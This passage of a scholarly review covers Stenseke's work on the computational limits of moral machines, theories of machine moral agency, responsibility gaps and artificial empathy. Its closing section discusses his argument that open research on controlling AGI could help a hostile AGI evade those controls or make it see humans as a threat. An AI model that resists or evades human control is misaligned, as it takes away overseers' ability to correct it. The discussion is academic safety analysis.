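The formula gives the number of examples needed, not the computing needed to find a good candidate. Finding one is NP-hard for some kinds of definition. The formula also assumes that the correct definition is on the list. Under the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible pattern, so a machine can learn only if somebody builds in assumptions about which patterns to expect. Stenseke thinks the main problem for moral machine learning is justifying these assumptions, rather than finding enough computing power. He also grants that large neural networks learn far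 better in practice than theory can explain.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

From these results, Stenseke "firmly" concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", meaning that no machine can find the exact best answer to every moral problem in a reasonable time.

The conclusion partly depends on P ≠ NP, which nobody had proved when the paper came out. It also depends on the extended Church–Turing thesis that no computer can be more than polynomially faster than a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The journal version makes the conclusion conditional on this thesis being "false", but the argument works only if the thesis is true, so the word is probably a slip.

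Some of the results would hold even if P equalled NP. Undecidable problems would still be undecidable. The rescue robot would still need to query its oracle about every plan, because if the oracle gives only the value of the plan queried, any plan the robot skips might be the best one.

A more serious limit is that these results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves every large input quickly, but many inputs are small or have a helpful structure. The robot with four actions never has more than 64 plans to compare. Stenseke says that intractability is not a great concern when the input is sure to stay small. Conversely, a problem that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable, although no computer could solve it for any interesting *n*.

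The results also mostly concern exact answers. Stenseke chose this focus because a strict reading of a normative theory requires the best action, and because anyone who accepts an approximation has to justify how far it may fall short. For example, if the best action has a moral value of 100 and the approximation achieves 50, they have to explain why 50 is enough.

Moral philosophers might answer that people only have to do what is permissible, which is often less than the best. Stenseke replies that we would still have to say what counts as permissible. That is true, but it is an ethical question, and people answer it all the time. A doctor who treats a patient well does nothing wrong by not finding the best possible treatment. A machine that needs only an acceptable plan can also stop at the first one it finds, as ConsExploit does, and this is often much faster than searching for the best.

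Approximation doesn't always help, though. Stenseke imagines a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child left alone may get up to mischief. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution to problems of this type. But their proof is also about the worst case, and real kindergartens manage without such a guarantee.

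Given its assumptions, the conclusion holds for exact answers to every case, but it rules out very little that anyone wants to build. No human is morally perfect in this sense either. Stenseke advises developers to aim for the best a machine can do with limited resources. He says this will surprise nobody who knows Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, the study of how agents decide with limited time and knowledge.

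He also acknowledges that the analysis may tell us little about real machines. It offers little insight into a self-driving car unless it accounts for what the particular car can do. The ethical problems people discuss most about care robots, such as deception and dignity, have little to do with the paper's calculations.

### The Moral Tractability Thesis

If limits on computing affect machines, they may affect people too. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, argued in 2008 that a theory of human thinking is inadequate if it requires computations that no mind could finish. Stenseke extends this argument to ethics. His Moral Tractability Thesis is that, "given some reasonable model of human moral cognition", computational tractability constrains morality, meaning "moral behavior, moral problem-solving, and moral cognition".

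In a more formal version, people can also solve problems that are hard in general but easy when one part of the input is small. Suppose a salad bar has 60 ingredients and only ten of them affect one another's taste. You could then try all 1,024 combinations of those ten, including the empty one, and judge the other 50 one at a time.

Stenseke proposes four uses for the thesis. Psychologists could use it to rule out theories of moral thinking that require too much computing. Philosophers could use it to test normative theories, on a computational version of "ought implies can": people should be able to solve the problems posed by a theory meant to guide them. It could also help us judge wrongdoers by distinguishing those who lacked the time or knowledge to find the right action from those who had both and still acted badly. Finally, it implies that some way of making decisions achieves the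 most moral value possible with an agent's limited resources.

The psychological use is the most promising, because researchers can test it against experiments. But it assumes that moral thinking is a kind of computation, and Stenseke stresses that anything his results imply about people is speculative. People also rely on emotions, shame and personal relationships, which the analysis leaves out. The word "reasonable" also makes the thesis hard to refute. Stenseke keeps the word vague on purpose, because researchers don't agree on what kind of computer the brain is, if it is one at all. If people turned out to solve a supposedly intractable moral problem, a defender of the thesis could choose another model of the brain.

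The thesis can count against a normative theory only if that theory is supposed to guide decisions, so it is no objection to Bentham's principle if the principle is only a standard for judging actions. Stenseke accepts this limit, but he asks what the point of a moral theory is if it can't inform decisions. A consequentialist could answer that we can use the theory to choose simpler rules, as in rule utilitarianism.

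To judge a wrongdoer, a court would need to know how long the decision would have taken that person. A complexity class doesn't give this, because it describes how the work grows as problems get larger, and the person faced one decision of a fixed size. An NP-hard problem may be easy if it has only four options, while someone with two seconds to act may not have time to solve a tractable one.

Even if a best way of deciding with limited resources exists, it may be very hard to find. Stenseke makes the same point about game theory. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Knowing that an equilibrium exists doesn't make it easy to compute, and finding the one that is best for everybody is NP-hard.

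## Moral agency, responsibility and AI risk, 2022 to 2026

Moral agency is the standing of a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for it. Stenseke's thesis introduces the idea with a self-driving car whose programmers make it hit as few people as possible, because they believe that this is right. The car acts on a moral rule, but it would be odd to blame it for the pedestrian it hits.

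Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this standing. Some look for inner capacities, usually rationality, autonomy and consciousness. Others look at the practices in which people blame, praise and make demands on one another, an approach that owes much to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson's followers think being responsible depends in some way on our practices of holding people responsible. Their opponents reply that it is fair to hold people responsible only if they already are.

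The two approaches usually give the same answer for adult humans but often give different answers for machines. Stenseke calls his own views on whether machines could have the inner capacities "consistently inconsistent".

### Klara from within and from outside

In *The Morality of Artificial Friends in Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, Stenseke (2022) tests both approaches on a fictional robot. Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's 2021 novel, is an Artificial Friend, a humanoid robot that parents buy to keep a teenager company. She looks after Josie, a seriously ill 14-year-old. Because Klara tells the story, readers can follow her thoughts, which they can't do with real people.

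Klara does well when judged "from within". She makes long-term plans and is good at guessing what people feel. She also makes mistakes, and because she runs on sunlight she comes to believe that the Sun has special powers.

Klara's autonomy is harder to judge. Stenseke uses Ylva von Gerber's analysis, on which someone is autonomous in relation to somebody else and with regard to a particular right or capacity. Klara can think for herself, but the people around her give her little freedom to do so. All her plans serve Josie, and her makers probably built in obedience.

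As for consciousness, Klara feels fear when she sees a bull and sadness for a beggar she believes is dead. But she never treats her own suffering as a reason for anyone to act, and Stenseke compares her to a perfect slave who can't see herself as a victim. He still concludes that, judged from within, she is a moral agent whom people should treat with respect, and that she has moral status, meaning others have reason to care about her for her own sake.

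The other characters see Klara only "from outside". They judge her by her behaviour, her role, their relationships with her and what they already believe about robots. A neighbour wonders aloud whether to treat her as a guest or as a vacuum cleaner.

Josie's mother secretly plans for Klara to "continue" Josie if the girl dies. The roboticist Mr Capaldi assures her that science has found nothing in Josie that Klara couldn't reproduce. Josie's father fears that Capaldi is right, but he expects the plan to fail anyway, because the mother could never bring herself to believe it. So even if Capaldi's theory of the mind were true, Klara couldn't take Josie's place in the family.

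Stenseke concludes that Klara's moral status and agency "ultimately depend on the views of others". This is convincing as a claim about how people will treat her, but less so as a claim about what they owe her. He also writes that Klara doesn't get the standing that the view from within suggests she deserves, and he compares the exclusion of robots with slavery and sexism, which makes sense only if other people can be wrong about her.

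The novel also persuaded Stenseke that an account of moral agency has to include an account of moral status. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* (2026), a book chapter by other researchers, suggests instead that a machine without consciousness might be a moral agent and still have no moral status.

### Capacities and practices

In March 2023, Stenseke presented a five-page paper, *Towards a Transrelational Theory of Moral Agency*, at a conference on human-robot interaction in Stockholm. It builds on the relational view of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who argue that a robot's moral status comes from its relationships rather than its inner properties. Stenseke (2023) adds that moral relationships include facts about a being's inner life and behaviour but also go beyond them. This gives inner capacities a role in the theory, whereas in the essay on Klara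 their moral relevance depended on other people's opinions.

The unpublished manuscript in the thesis, "Knowing and owing each-other", develops the idea. By the time he wrote it, Stenseke had come to suspect that nobody may ever settle whether a machine is rational, autonomous and conscious. If consciousness is a kind of computation, there may be no obvious technical barrier to building machines that meet the criteria of several leading theories, as Patrick Butlin and colleagues found in 2023. If it isn't, people may never be able to tell whether a machine is conscious, and they could then welcome machines that feel nothing or exploit machines that suffer.

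Humans may not fully meet the standard either. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt have found that people often judge first and look for reasons afterwards. Stenseke suggests that the rational, autonomous agent may be an ideal people hope to live up to rather than a description of them.

He is still inclined to think conscious machines are possible in principle, because natural processes produced consciousness in us. But he thinks any attempt to build one should wait until the ethics have been debated as seriously as those of human cloning.

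In the thesis he distinguishes two ways of deciding who is a moral agent. A "capacities-first" approach begins with a general test. Any being with certain capacities is a moral agent, so a robot that has them is one too, in any setting. A "practice-first" approach begins with a particular setting, such as a friendship or a workplace, and what its members expect of one another. It then identifies the capacities somebody needs to take part. A general test misses differences between settings, such as the things we expect of a close friend that would be odd to expect of a stranger.

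In the manuscript, Stenseke argues that capacities and practices shape each other through evolution and cultural history, as children grow up, and in everyday dealings. A child, for example, learns to answer for what she does partly because adults treat her as someone who can, and they ask more of her as she gets better at it. What counts as a moral agent in a given setting results from this process and can change.

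Suppose an AI companion tells a user's sister something the user had shared in confidence. The user is hurt and reproaches it, and it apologises. On a capacities-first approach, whether it did wrong depends on facts about its inner life that nobody may be able to establish. On a simple practice-first approach, the reproach and the apology might be enough to make it a moral agent, at least for this user.

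Under Stenseke's theory, it matters whether the reproach makes the companion more discreet over time, whether the user comes to rely on that discretion, and whether other people would find the demand reasonable. At the moment the companion would probably fall short, since its maker could change its behaviour overnight with an update. Stenseke thinks dealings between humans and machines aren't yet stable and regular enough to produce norms that apply more widely. He is more excited by the prospect of entirely new kinds of relationship, which people needn't measure against human ones.

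Slavery and misogyny are the hardest cases for Stenseke's theory. He points out that both denied people recognition as moral agents although they plainly had the capacities. He uses this against theories based on practice alone, but it is also a problem for his own. If practices help to make somebody a moral agent, then enslaved people were less than full moral agents in the societies that enslaved them, and the slaveholders were partly right. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say that the practice was mistaken because of the capacities these people had. But then the capacities make someone a moral agent, and the practice only affects whether others recognise them as one.

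A defender could answer that enslaved people had moral practices of their own, in which they held one another and their owners to account. Stenseke also separates what moral agency is from what it should be, so he can describe an unjust practice without endorsing it. These replies preserve the theory as an account of how moral agency develops, but they don't provide a way to decide which practices to change, which we would need before admitting a machine to the moral community or keeping it out.

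Like Stenseke, Dorna Behdadi starts from practice in the 2023 Gothenburg thesis *Nonhuman Moral Agency*, and challenges the assumption that only humans can be moral agents.

### Building for a practice

In his thesis, Stenseke concludes that engineers should develop moral machines "bottom-up", here meaning from the human practices the machines will enter. This makes the question of full moral agency less urgent. He recommends that engineers not try to reproduce human moral agency at all.

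In 2021 he proposed more modest substitutes for the three inner capacities. A machine can pursue goals effectively without being able to reflect on its own thinking. It can work on its own while people can still step in. It can also learn from rewards that play some of the role of human preferences, without being able to suffer.

Engineers designing a robot for a care home can sensibly start from how the home already works. The staff know things about dignity and routine that no ethical theory contains, and engineers can learn these by watching and asking. But a practice can also be bad, and a robot that fits perfectly into a neglectful home will neglect its residents too. Stenseke allows for this by asking engineers to justify a machine as well as fit it to its surroundings, so somebody still has to judge the practice by an outside standard.

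### Who answers for a machine

If machines aren't moral agents, somebody else has to be responsible for the harm they do. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes nobody can be held responsible. The maker of a learning machine may not be able to predict what it will do, and its user doesn't control each decision. If it causes harm and nobody was malicious or careless, there seems to be no fitting person to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

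In *Responsibility before freedom* (2025, first published online in 2024), Shervin MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke propose a way to close the responsibility gap. They argue that people have the right to act freely only if they recognise the same right in others and accept blame or punishment when they violate it. Small children can't do this, so nobody gives them the full right. On their account, autonomous machines can't do it either, and therefore have no right of their own to act freely.

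However, a user can lend a machine their own right, so that it acts on their behalf. The user keeps the duties attached to that right and has to answer for what the machine does. A responsibility gap appears only if we forget that the machine was never entitled to act freely on its own.

MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke use "user" to mean whoever chooses to employ the machine for some purpose. The user of a driverless taxi is the company that runs it, not the passenger. In war, the users are military and political leaders, or the state itself. If a manufacturer was careless, the manufacturer is to blame, so there is no responsibility gap.

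This is simpler than many earlier proposals, and it treats driving and warfare alike. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, by contrast, would hold manufacturers responsible for self-driving cars but thinks armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because nobody could be responsible for what they do. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke also reject the idea that knowing something might go wrong makes users responsible. Anybody who goes on holiday knows they might be mugged, but that doesn't make them responsible for the mugging.

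They admit that the user's responsibility is of a restricted kind, like responsibility for harm caused by accident. Their example is a passer-by who helps an old man load furniture into a car and later learns that the furniture was stolen. They say the passer-by is responsible for enabling the theft, though not in the way the thief is.

The example shows the argument's weakest point. Most of us would expect the passer-by to help get the furniture back, but few would blame or punish them. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke set out to find somebody who is blameworthy or punishable, and they criticise as scapegoating a rival proposal in which a senior officer agrees in advance to take the blame. If the innocent user of a machine is like the innocent passer-by, the theory gives a good reason to make users pay compensation, but it doesn't satisfy the desire to blame somebody.

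Another worry is that manufacturers will take less care if users carry the responsibility. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke reply that careless manufacturers remain responsible, and that cautious users will prefer safer machines. The second reply is plausible for a taxi company that can compare safety records, but less so for a private buyer who can't. They acknowledge that cases with several users need more work.

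### Empathy, consciousness and politics

Stenseke has also written with Alexander Tagesson about whether machines can empathise. In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024), they argue that the potential of artificial empathy should not be judged by today's systems. According to the journal editorial *Insights in emotion science*, they also argue that people may come to see some artificial empathy as real. However, people's attitudes may be slow to follow improvements in its quality, since *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports the finding stated in its title.

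With Asger Kirkeby-Hinrup and Morten Overgaard, Stenseke assessed the Conscious Turing Machine, Lenore and Manuel Blum's model of consciousness based on theoretical computer science. He cites the paper in his thesis when he points out that such models inherit philosophers' and neuroscientists' disagreements about what consciousness is. In *The psychology of LLM interactions* (2025), Kirkeby-Hinrup and Stenseke discuss how people experience language models, including the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at something almost human.

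The 2025 book chapter "Optipolitis" asks whether politics is an optimisation problem, a matter of finding the policy that scores best on some measure. The title's "-itis" ending, as in the name of a disease, suggests a sceptical answer. In the thesis, Stenseke makes the related argument that fitting an AI model to everyone's preferences will inevitably violate some people's.

### Whether to talk about controlling AGI

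Stenseke largely avoided the risks of superintelligence in the thesis, but he was already working on them. He had read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, about ten years earlier. In *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he recalls wondering whether public discussion of how to control a superintelligence would help it resist control. He dismissed the thought as silly, then returned to it and found that hardly anybody had examined it.

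In *Counter-productivity and suspicion*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in July, Stenseke (2025) gives two arguments against talking about the control problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI would match or exceed human abilities across most kinds of task, and the control problem is how people could keep control of one whose goals might conflict with theirs.

Open discussion of how to control AGI may defeat its own purpose, because a hostile AGI could use the published work to get around those controls. It may also make an AGI more likely to treat people as a threat. The two risks are independent, because the second comes from what the discussion reveals about people's intentions and could exist even if every published idea about control were useless.

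Both arguments depend on whether silence would keep an AGI from learning anything important, which is doubtful for the second. Decades of discussion are already public, and a machine clever enough to be dangerous could probably guess that people would want to control it. If it then discovered that they had been planning in secret, it might find that more threatening than an open debate. The first argument is stronger because it also applies to unpublished details. But researchers who keep those details secret lose critics who might have found mistakes in their work.

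Stenseke thinks the arguments probably also extend, though less directly, to alignment research, which aims to give an AGI goals that fit human interests. If so, silence would have much greater drawbacks, because it would cover a far larger part of AI safety research.

He defends both arguments against objections but leaves open whether researchers should adopt the policy. He claims only "pro tanto" support for silence, meaning that the arguments count in its favour but other considerations may outweigh them. He also recommends topics that people can safely discuss either way.

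He had put the case more firmly in a talk five months earlier. In the talk's abstract, printed in Chalmers' *First rule of the AI control problem* (2025), the two arguments "independently recommend" silence, and work on control that isn't secret "will" make humanity appear threatening, whereas in the article it "may". Nothing in the abstract suggests that the case might be inconclusive. The forum post is somewhere in between. Stenseke writes there that secrecy "follows from" the arguments, but then quotes the article's more cautious summary.

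The article's wording is easier to defend, since nobody knows how an AGI would interpret human precautions. Stenseke asked the forum's readers for their views, but nobody seems to have published a reply to the article. There is also no record of a new publication by him in 2026.
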